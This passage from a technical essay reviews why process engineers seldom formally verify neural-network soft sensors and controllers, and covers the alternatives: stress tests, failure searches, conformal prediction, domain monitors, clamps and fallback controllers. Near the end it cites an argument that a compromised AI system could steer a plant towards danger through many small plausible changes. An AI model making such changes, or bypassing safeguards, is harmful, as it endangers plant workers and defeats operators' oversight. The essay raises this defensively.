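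Process engineers are better placed because they can often state a partial requirement, such as the direction in which an estimate should move or a mass balance that a surrogate model should satisfy. Writing down such a requirement is useful even without a verifier. For example, if an estimate must rise with temperature, an engineer can test this on thousands of random pairs of inputs in a few seconds, and may find a violation before installing anything.

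The objection is strongest for accuracy, which usually matters most at the plant. It is also strong for fault detectors that use data from many instruments, because engineers may not know in advance what the next fault will look like.

### Attacks are rarer than drift and faults

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies should not pay for models trained to resist attacks. Let *A* be the accuracy of the ordinary model, *p* the share of its inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy lost by making it robust. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, that no attack on the robust model does, and that all errors cost the same. The robust model is then worth having only if

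*z* < *A* × *p*

If a standard model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacked, a robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy and still be worth using. A soft sensor that reads the plant's own instruments probably faces almost no attacks, so by this reasoning it should give up almost no accuracy. Raff and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which only six of 28 companies were ready to assign staff to building robust models.

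The formula concerns robust training, however. Verifying an existing network leaves its accuracy unchanged.

Harmful inputs can also arise without an attacker. An optimiser tends to converge on inputs where a surrogate is wrong, even if they make up only a millionth of the domain and routine operation may never reach them. The rarity of attacks is therefore a poor reason to skip verification for surrogates.

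Drift is a stronger objection, though how strong depends on what drifts. If the temperature sensor in the toy example slowly comes to read 0.1 too high, a stability certificate can cover the error. But if the catalyst ages so that the true impurity is 0.3 higher at the same temperature and flow, the network still gives the same outputs. Every certificate then remains valid while every estimate is 0.3 too low.

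Lawrence and colleagues list sensor failures, data transmission problems, outliers, shutdowns and plant upsets as possible causes of poor soft-sensor estimates. That fits the view that ordinary faults matter more than attacks, but none of these studies measures how often each occurs in process plants.

### Networks are too large

This is no longer a good reason not to verify most soft sensors and surrogates, since current verifiers quickly prove or disprove properties of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which are larger.

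Size is still a problem for networks that inspect products with cameras or process long histories from many instruments. Verifying even these networks can be manageable over small regions of inputs, but a property that covers wide ranges may still be too hard to verify, as the veriFIRE team found with its blur property.

### Retrained models need new proofs

A certificate covers one set of weights, so retraining the network invalidates the certificate. A similar problem, keeping proofs up to date as code changes, came up in 12 of the 29 interviews that Brugger and colleagues analysed. Some AI teams retrain often. Wang and colleagues describe one that refreshes its recommendation model every week and another that retrains its forgery detector after finding 50 new fake documents.

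Soft sensors seem to change less. Lawrence and colleagues found that under a third of published soft sensors adapt to new data. They also report that plants retrain a soft sensor less often than they correct its bias by shifting its estimates towards the latest laboratory results.

A bias correction can leave much of a certificate valid. If the plant adds a constant *b* to the toy estimate, the slopes do not change, so proofs of monotonicity and stability still hold. The minimum and maximum outputs move by *b*. The toy network's maximum is 2, so the limit of 2.5 holds for any correction up to 0.5. Its minimum in the hot region is 1.6, so the requirement of at least 1.5 there holds for any correction down to −0.1. Engineers can work out these limits on the correction once and have the control system check each correction against them.

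If a small network's weights change, the simplest option is to run the verifier again. A two-minute check is practical even with weekly retraining. For harder problems, the verifier may be able to reuse part of the old proof.

The proof that the toy output stays below 2.5 needed three cases. Suppose retraining changes the hidden neurons to

*h*₁ = ReLU(1.1*x*₁ + *x*₂)

*h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ − 0.9*x*₂)

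with *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂ as before. The verifier can start from the same three cases and compute new limits:

- If *h*₁ is inactive, *y* is at most 1.9.
- If *h*₁ is active and *h*₂ is inactive, *y* is at most 2.1.
- If both are active, *y* = 2.1*x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂, which is at most 2.2.

All three are below 2.5, so the proof is complete without a new search. If one case had failed, the verifier would have had to split only that case further. The method is sound because the cases still cover every input and the verifier recomputes every limit.

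The rules that a verifier learns from contradictions are less safe to reuse. In the hot region, the original toy network never has both neurons inactive, so the verifier can learn a rule to skip that case. If retraining added an offset of −1 to each neuron, both would receive −0.2 at *x*₁ = 0.8, *x*₂ = 0, and the old rule would make the verifier skip a case that now occurs. The incremental method of Elsaleh and colleagues therefore requires every question to concern the same network, so it does not reuse proofs for a retrained version. They also describe earlier methods that restart the search from the final cases of a previous run, as in the example above.

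Just-in-time soft sensors build a new local model as each sample arrives, so a certificate might last for only one prediction. But Lawrence and colleagues report that the most common choice for these local models is partial least squares. Such models are linear, so a single calculation gives the exact maximum output over a box of inputs. The plant could run that check on every new model before using it.

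### Many plant models are not neural networks

Plant engineers may rarely verify neural networks because they have few of them. Only two of the 13 soft sensors that Lawrence and colleagues found in reported industrial use were neural networks. One was a regression tree, and the rest were linear models or methods that commonly predict from similarity to training examples, such as support vector machines and Gaussian processes.

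Engineers can still prove worst-case limits for other models. A tree ensemble adds or averages the outputs of many decision trees, each of which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs and returns a fixed number. Consider two trees whose outputs are added:

- The first returns 1.4 if the scaled temperature is above 0, and 0.2 otherwise.
- The second returns 1.5 if the temperature is below −0.2, and 0.9 otherwise.

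Adding the largest output of each tree gives 2.9, which is too high to prove a limit of 2.5. But no temperature is both above 0 and below −0.2, so those two outputs can't occur together, and the largest possible sum is 1.4 + 0.9 = 2.3. Ashmore and colleagues describe VoRF, a verifier for random forests that divides the input domain and systematically works through the possible combinations in this way.

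The number of combinations can grow quickly with the number of inputs. A hundred trees with seven questions each have 700 thresholds. With two inputs, these divide the domain into at most about 123,000 rectangles, which a computer can check one by one. With six inputs there could be 2.7 trillion regions, so the verifier has to rule out many at once, as it does with ReLU patterns. Trees also do poorly on stability because their outputs jump. At a temperature of 0, the example's output jumps from 1.1 to 2.3, so no stability requirement with a tolerance below 1.2 can hold there.

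A Gaussian process typically predicts by adding up one bell-shaped curve for each training record, each multiplied by a weight. A curve is highest at its own record and falls with distance, so the verifier can bound it over a box of inputs by evaluating it at the points in the box nearest to and farthest from that record. Suppose a model has one input and records at 0 and 1, and both curves have a weight, height and width of 1. Between the two records, each curve is at most 1, so the prediction is at most 2. After the verifier splits the range in half, the upper bound falls to 1.88. Further splitting brings it closer to the true maximum of 1.76. Support vector machines and relevance vector machines with bell-shaped curves have the same form. As with splitting inputs for neural networks, the method suits models with few inputs.

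Some process engineers already solve verification problems but call them global optimisation. Lawrence and colleagues describe global optimisers that find a guaranteed best solution to problems containing a trained neural network, Gaussian process or set of boosted trees. Researchers have used them for reactors, whole flowsheets and the choice of catalysts. A model's guaranteed maximum over a region also shows whether its output can exceed a limit there, so an engineer who runs such an optimiser already has most of what a verifier provides.

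Recurrent networks are harder to verify over many steps. Lawrence and colleagues counted 57 publications on recurrent soft sensors, 53 of which used industrial data, but none reported industrial use.

### Skills, tools and licences are scarce

Interviewees mentioned the need for expertise in 19 of the 29 interviews on deductive verification. *The expert survey on formal method* (Garavel, 2020) describes a similar result from aerospace, where 31 people from nine organisations named education, software tools and the industrial environment as the main barriers to formal methods. Aerospace companies have more reason than most to learn these methods, so the barriers are probably at least as high in process plants.

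Network verifiers can also be hard to use. The developers of the navigation system had trouble installing them, partly because the tools relied on outdated software, and often had to convert the network and data into another format. They also noticed that most of the supplied examples were for classification, whereas a soft sensor estimates a number. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) offers the partial explanation that researchers have prioritized efficient algorithms over support for the people who write specifications.

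Plants may not have the network in a form they can verify. Lawrence and colleagues explain that contractors such as Honeywell and Yokogawa build many soft sensors with their own software. A plant that buys one may be unable to export the network's weights, in which case only the supplier can verify the network.

Licences are a smaller obstacle than skills. A soft sensor already has continuing costs for software licences and in-house experts, but the verifiers α,β-CROWN and Marabou are free to download, though some methods rely on commercial solvers.

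The skills barrier is also falling. Vibecheck showed that AI programming tools can help build a competitive verifier, and installing an existing one or converting a small network is much easier. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* dates from 2024, so some of the difficulties it describes may be less serious now. An AI tool can still produce a valid proof of the wrong statement, so an engineer has to check that the property matches what the plant requires.

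### Errors cost money but seldom safety

Lawrence and colleagues write that a process engineer usually begins a soft-sensor project by estimating how much money it will save. Verification adds to the project's cost but not to its estimated savings, unless someone can estimate how much the errors it would prevent would cost.

Suppose verification costs $15,000 a year in staff time and a spoiled batch costs $100,000. Verification then pays for itself if it prevents one spoiled batch every six or seven years. A soft sensor that only advises operators can cause only limited losses, because a laboratory sample will usually reveal a bad estimate within a day. Verification is much more likely to pay for itself when the network controls an expensive batch from start to finish.

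Engineers deciding whether a proof is worthwhile should also consider easier ways to prevent the same errors. If a search for counterexamples takes an afternoon and finds most of the faults, the proof is worth the effort only if dealing with the few that remain justifies it.

The argument fails when a network itself performs a safety function. For the strictest safety level, Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues put the acceptable rate of dangerous failures at about one in a billion hours of operation, or one in roughly 114,000 years. Ten years of plant data cannot demonstrate a rate that low, so testing alone would not be enough. Aerospace companies already face a similar problem, and *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace* describes formal verification as a promising way for them to satisfy certification authorities.

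### Which reasons have the best evidence

The table lists the reasons from best to worst supported. The order is a judgement, since most of the interview evidence is about ordinary software.

| Reason | Evidence | Uses for which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Skills and usable tools are scarce | Consistent across software, aerospace and published network projects | Suppliers and large companies that can spread the work over many plants |
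| Errors seldom threaten safety | Criticality was the most common point in the software interviews | Safety functions, and product release without a laboratory test |
| Requirements are hard to state | Common in the software interviews, and supported by experience with networks | Estimates whose direction is known, and surrogates that must respect a balance |
| Few plant models are neural networks | 11 of 13 reported industrial soft sensors used other methods | Linear models, and tree or kernel models with few inputs, which other methods can verify |
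| Drift and faults matter more than attacks | Plausible, but nobody has counted them in plants | Surrogates inside optimisers, and models that must tolerate a known sensor error |
| Retraining makes proofs expire | True, but often cheap to fix | Small networks, and soft sensors that receive only bias corrections |
| Networks are too large | Contradicted by competition results for small networks | Most soft sensors, surrogates and small controllers |

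The skills shortage has the most evidence behind it now, but it is also the most likely to ease as AI tools take over more of the installation, conversion and programming. The difficulty of stating requirements will probably last longer, because better software can help an engineer express a requirement but cannot supply knowledge of the process that nobody has.

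## What industry uses in place of proof

Plants that don't use formal proofs rely on tests, statistics, monitoring and ordinary control logic. Some of these can show things that a verifier cannot, such as how close a soft sensor's estimates usually are to the laboratory results. Others provide worst-case guarantees, such as a single line of code that limits the output.

### Stress tests on simulated sensor faults

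The Industrial AI Robustness Card, which its developers propose for industrial models where formal guarantees seem impractical, is a standard form for recording how a model copes with realistic disturbances. It has five parts:

- General information, such as the version and provider of the model and where the plant uses it
- Intended use, including what the model is not for
- Data, including its source, its quality and the operating domain
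- Evaluation, with several measures of accuracy, the uncertainty of the estimates and the results of stress tests
- Known limitations

Engineers test the model on records collected after its training data. They list stress scenarios, preferably real ones such as an unusual batch, and simulate sensor faults where real examples are scarce. For each scenario, they recompute every measure of accuracy, make any simulated fault gradually worse, and note where the model performs worst.

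The developers filled in a card for their simulated penicillin soft sensor. Most of the work was organising the data and scenarios; software could then produce the card almost automatically. The study shows that a small team can produce such a card, but it does not show that plants using one have fewer failures.

The card takes its method of simulating faults from *Quantifying Robustness* (2025), which argues that formal verification and adversarial attacks represent real industrial conditions poorly. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) followed with a larger benchmark, which adds eight kinds of fault to a model's inputs, one at a time. The table gives fault sizes in standard deviations of the affected measurement.

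| Fault | Strongest version tested |
|---|---|
| Drift | Readings shifted by 0.75 |
| Attenuation | Swings reduced to a quarter of their size |
| Noise | Random errors with a standard deviation of 1 |
| Spike | One reading wrong by 7.5 |
| Stretched time | Part of the record slowed by a factor of 5 |
| Compressed time | Part of the record speeded up by a factor of 10 |
| Stuck sensor | One value repeated for the whole record |
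| Missing data | Half the record lost on every instrument |

The models read 96 hours of measurements and forecast air pollution, wind-turbine power, transformer readings or road traffic. For each fault, the benchmark picks severities at random, from harmless to the strongest version, and computes

degradation = (mean squared error with the fault) / (mean squared error without it)

A model's score is its largest degradation over the eight faults.

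Accuracy on clean data was a poor guide to this score. On the traffic data, PatchTST had the lowest clean error of the seven models compared, 0.453, but the second-largest degradation. A forecast can also degrade little and still be inaccurate. Repeating the previous day's traffic gave a degradation of only 1.21, but its clean error was 1.270, almost three times PatchTST's.

Training against adversarial attacks reduced degradation on the pollution and wind-turbine data, where noise did the most harm, but increased it on the traffic data. So even if attacks are rare in industrial plants, training against them can sometimes help with ordinary faults.

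The score is the largest of eight averages, so it is not a worst-case guarantee. If a fault leaves the squared error at 1 in 999 records and raises it to 1,001 in one more, the degradation is only 2, even though one forecast is disastrous. Windmann and colleagues also warn that their scores "cannot certify safety", since the benchmark does not estimate how often each fault occurs or test combinations of faults.

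Stress tests and proofs could use the same scenarios. For a given record and set of instruments, the only unknown in a drift fault is the size of the shift. Adding a layer in front of the network, as in the veriFIRE project, would let a verifier check every shift from 0 to 0.75 at once. That would partly answer the objection that proofs deal with unrealistic disturbances.

### Searching for failures

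Stress tests sample faults at random, while attacks search for inputs that cause errors. *On the Formal Robustness Evaluation for AI-based Industrial Systems* (Khedher, Awadid et al., 2024) combines attacks with formal proof in three stages. Developers first try to prove that the network is robust. If the network is too complex for a proof, they attack it. If an attack succeeds, they strengthen the network, for example by adding noisy copies of the training data.

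Later in the same paper, Khedher and colleagues recommend starting with attacks, because it is too early to attempt a proof if an attack already defeats the network. This order makes more sense, and it worked well in the Airbus study.

Gradient masking, one of the defences they list, hides the slopes that many attacks follow, so those attacks fail even though harmful inputs may still exist. If they do, a sound verifier could not certify the network against them, but a plant that relied on attacks alone might accept it. Khedher and colleagues had not yet applied the three stages to a real industrial case, and they consider the available methods for time series not advanced enough.

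Attacks are more useful to a plant if they stick to inputs that could occur. In *Hierarchical Testing with Rabbit Optimization for Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested a model that predicts how a hydrogen fuel cell will age. Their method starts from typical records where the model seems sensitive, then looks for the smallest change that moves the prediction by more than a set amount without breaking physical constraints. It found weaknesses in a state-of-the-art model. Because it needs only the model's outputs, a plant could use it on a soft sensor whose supplier keeps the weights secret.

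### How much failure-free testing can show

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each independent trial. The chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, engineers set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet* (Cook, 2010) gives this derivation, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. Engineers therefore need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 1,000 trials. A single failure in 3,000 trials would raise the upper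 limit on the failure rate to about one in 630.

For 99% confidence, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.6. Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, used this kind of evidence for its computer-based protection system. Testers ran 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim that the system would fail at most once in 1,000 demands.

Ladkin (2015), in *Statistical Assessment of SW*, notes that such claims assume that future inputs follow the same distribution as the tests and that the testers detect every failure. Both assumptions are hard to meet for a soft sensor. Engineers need a laboratory result to detect a bad estimate, and at one result per eight-hour shift, 3,000 results take 1,000 days. The plant may change in that time, and if engineers retrain the model, the count starts again.

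The trials must also be independent. A soft sensor that gives an estimate every minute produces 3,000 estimates in 50 hours, but if the plant runs steadily throughout, those estimates are closer to one trial than to 3,000 independent ones.

Safety functions that work continuously need far more evidence than those that act only on demand. According to *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, even at the lowest level of IEC 61508, the general functional-safety standard, a continuous function may fail dangerously at most once in 100,000 hours. Showing that by testing takes 300,000 failure-free hours, or 34 years on one plant. An on-demand function at the same level may fail once in ten demands, so about 30 successful demands are enough.

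A computer can test some requirements, such as a limit on the output, on millions of random inputs because these tests need no laboratory results. The tests can still miss small faults. If a model with six inputs fails only in a box that spans a twentieth of each input's range, a million random tests have less than a 2% chance of hitting it. A fault this rare hardly matters for a soft sensor if the random inputs resemble those in operation, but it matters more for a surrogate inside an optimiser.

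### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts a range around each estimate and guarantees how often such ranges contain the true value. It works with any model and deals directly with accuracy, which a verifier usually cannot do. For the toy soft sensor, engineers could proceed as follows:

1. Set aside 99 laboratory results that played no part in training.
2. Compute the size of the error for each one, |laboratory result − estimate|.
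3. Sort the errors and take the 90th smallest, say 0.15.
4. Report each later estimate as *y* ± 0.15.

In general, with *n* results and a permitted miss rate α, step 3 takes the error at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If *q* is that error, then

P(the true value lies between *y* − *q* and *y* + *q*) ≥ 1 − α

In the example, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the 99 old ones. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the range contains the true value.

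This argument holds only if the old and new records are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probabilities. *Nonexchangeable conformal risk control* points out that exchangeability often fails when data are correlated over time, as plant data usually are.

Drift can invalidate the guarantee without any visible sign. If an ageing catalyst raises the true impurity by 0.3 without changing the prediction, the range of ±0.15 contains the true value only if the prediction would otherwise have been at least 0.15 too high. At most about 10% of predictions were that far off before the drift, so coverage falls from 90% to about 10% or less, while the operator still sees ±0.15. Kasa (2023) found a smaller drop in image classifiers, whose coverage fell below the 90% target on altered sets of images. Adaptive versions of the method widen the range after a miss, but a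 miss can be detected only when the laboratory result arrives.

The guarantee is also an average over all conditions. If start-ups make up 10% of the records, the ranges could be right in all normal operation, wrong in every start-up, and still meet a 90% target. Higher targets take more data. A 99.9% range needs at least 999 laboratory results, which take about 11 months to collect at one per shift.

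### Monitoring the operating domain

All this evidence applies only to conditions like those the engineers tested. Under a draft ISO/IEC standard on statistical methods, still under development in mid-2026, developers should regularly collect data from the running system and check that the model still meets its original thresholds, with more frequent checks where the risk is higher.

The simplest monitor compares each input with an allowed range. IBISBAHub, a repository for biotechnology models, lists such ranges for the eight inputs of a penicillin soft sensor, including a temperature of 298 to 308 K and a pH of 5.5 to 7.5. It also gives an expected output of 0 to 50 grams per litre. These ranges are already in the form a verifier needs to check an output-range property.

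Range checks miss impossible combinations of readings. The same list allows 10–21% oxygen and 0–10% carbon dioxide in the gas leaving the fermenter. A reading of 10% oxygen and no carbon dioxide would pass, although cells that use up that much oxygen also give off carbon dioxide. The Robustness Card suggests a density estimate as an alternative. This method places a bell-shaped curve on each training record and adds up the curves, so a low total means the training data contains few similar inputs.

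A stuck sensor can pass both checks, because its last value was normal. *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?* (2026) compared four forecasting models as fault detectors on 12 building energy meters. Spikes and sudden drops were fairly easy to detect, but every model did poorly on stuck and flat signals. A simple rule that flags any reading that stays exactly the same for half an hour may do better, since most real instruments fluctuate slightly.

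No check on the inputs can detect an aged catalyst if temperature and flow stay normal. Engineers have to compare the estimates with laboratory results, which may arrive hours or days late, and until then the plant runs on estimates that may be wrong. *STAMM* describes free monitoring software designed for this delay. Its developers tested it on a simulated penicillin fermentation. According to a reply in the forum thread *How do you know when a soft sensor / inferential model*, the usual danger is a "plausible-looking prediction" outside the validated range, more than a model that obviously fails.

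Domain monitoring also makes certificates more useful. If engineers prove a property for a box of inputs, and the control system discards the network's output whenever an input falls outside that box, the property holds for every network estimate the plant uses. The monitor needs only two comparisons per input variable.

### Clamps and rate limits

A clamp replaces any output outside a fixed range with the nearest permitted value:

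output = min(*U*, max(*L*, *f*(*x*)))

The clamped output lies between *L* and *U* for every input and every network, including one that engineers have retrained or bought without its weights. This is a worst-case guarantee that doesn't require verifying the network. But even this simple safeguard can contain a bug. For example, dividing zero by zero gives a special floating-point value called "not a number". If *y* has this value, the test *y* > 2.5 is false, so a clamp written as "if *y* > 2.5, set *y* to 2.5" would leave it unchanged.

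A clamp limits the size of an output but does not make it right. In the tank example, where *x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) + 0.5*u*(*t*), the faulty controller *u* = *x* turned a deviation of 1 into 58 after ten steps. With *u* clamped between −1 and 1, the deviation grows by 0.5 per step and reaches 6 in the same ten steps. The clamp gives operators more time to respond but does not stop the temperature from drifting.

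A rate limit restricts how much the output can change from one step to the next. This prevents sudden jumps, but it can also delay a necessary correction. Suppose the correct controller, *u* = −*x*, may change its output by only 0.1 per step. Starting from a deviation of 1 with the heating off, it builds up cooling slowly, cannot reduce it in time, and overshoots the target by 0.25 before settling. Without the rate limit, it would not overshoot.

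Engineers can also limit what the network controls. A study presented at DYCOPS 2025, a process-control conference, used reinforcement learning to reduce the electricity costs of an air-separation plant. It compared an agent that controlled the plant directly with one that only set targets for a conventional predictive controller. The second arrangement kept the plant within its limits more reliably, at a comparable operating cost.

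### Fallback controllers and safety filters

A fallback controller is a simple, well-understood controller that takes over when the plant gets too close to a limit. Suppose the tank's deviation must never exceed 2 and the heating is clamped between −1 and 1. The control system uses the network while the deviation is at most 1.5, and otherwise switches to *u* = −*x*, with the same clamp. Two cases prove that this is enough:

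- If the deviation is at most 1.5, the network can add at most 0.5, so the next deviation is at most 2.
- If it is between 1.5 and 2, the fallback applies full heating or cooling towards the target, so the next deviation is at most 1.5.

The proof doesn't depend on what the network computes, so it guarantees safety but not good control. With the faulty network *u* = *x*, a deviation of 1 would climb to 2, drop to 1.5 when the fallback took over, and then cycle between 1.5 and 2 forever.

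A predictive safety filter intervenes more gently, using a plant model at each step to find the action closest to the network's choice that still allows the plant to stay safe. In the tank, at a deviation of 1.8, the network's choice of *u* = 1 would lead to 2.3. The filter reduces it to 0.4, which leads to exactly 2, where cooling is still available. Plants with delays or momentum need a longer plan that ends in a state where a fallback can keep the plant safe. If the filter cannot find a new plan, it can follow the rest of the last one. Barrier functions can serve the same purpose without planning several steps ahead.

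Planning at every step takes computing power, which can defeat the purpose of a network that replaces a predictive controller, as CERN's does. A fallback with a fixed switching point needs only a few lines of code, but it may interrupt a good network more often than necessary.

Both methods depend on an accurate plant model and accurate sensors. If unmodelled disturbances can add 0.1 per step, the tank's switching point must drop from 1.5 to 1.4. If the thermometer sticks at a deviation of 1, neither method will detect the tank overheating, which is another reason to give the safety instrumented system its own sensor.

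*Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* (Koelemij, 2026) argues from long experience in process automation that safety depends more on what an AI system is allowed to change than on how capable it is. Koelemij would let such systems advise and optimise, but never change trip settings, suppress safety functions or bypass independent safeguards. He also warns that a compromised system could move the plant towards danger through many small changes that each seem plausible. A clamp or rate limit on each step would not stop this, so engineers also need fixed limits on the total change.

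### Where a formal proof fits

The two-case proof for the tank avoids most of the difficulties that discourage plant engineers from verifying networks. It works for a network of any size, still holds after retraining, and concerns a limit the plant already has. Engineers can extend it by verifying the control program, for example by checking that no input gets past the clamp, that the fallback takes over at the right point, and that a manual override cannot leave it switched off. CERN built PLCverif to check ordinary PLC logic of this kind.

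Verifying the network as well can reduce unnecessary interventions. If a verifier proves that the network always pushes the tank towards its target when the deviation is between 1 and 1.5, the fallback should rarely have to act. The plant can still operate safely if that proof fails or the verifier times out.

Soft sensors are harder to protect with external safeguards, because no filter has access to the true concentration, and neither a clamp nor a domain monitor can correct a wrong slope. Monotonicity is therefore still worth verifying, or building into the model, when a soft sensor feeds a control loop. A surrogate inside an optimiser is often easier to check, because engineers can run the original simulation once at the recommended operating point and compare the results.
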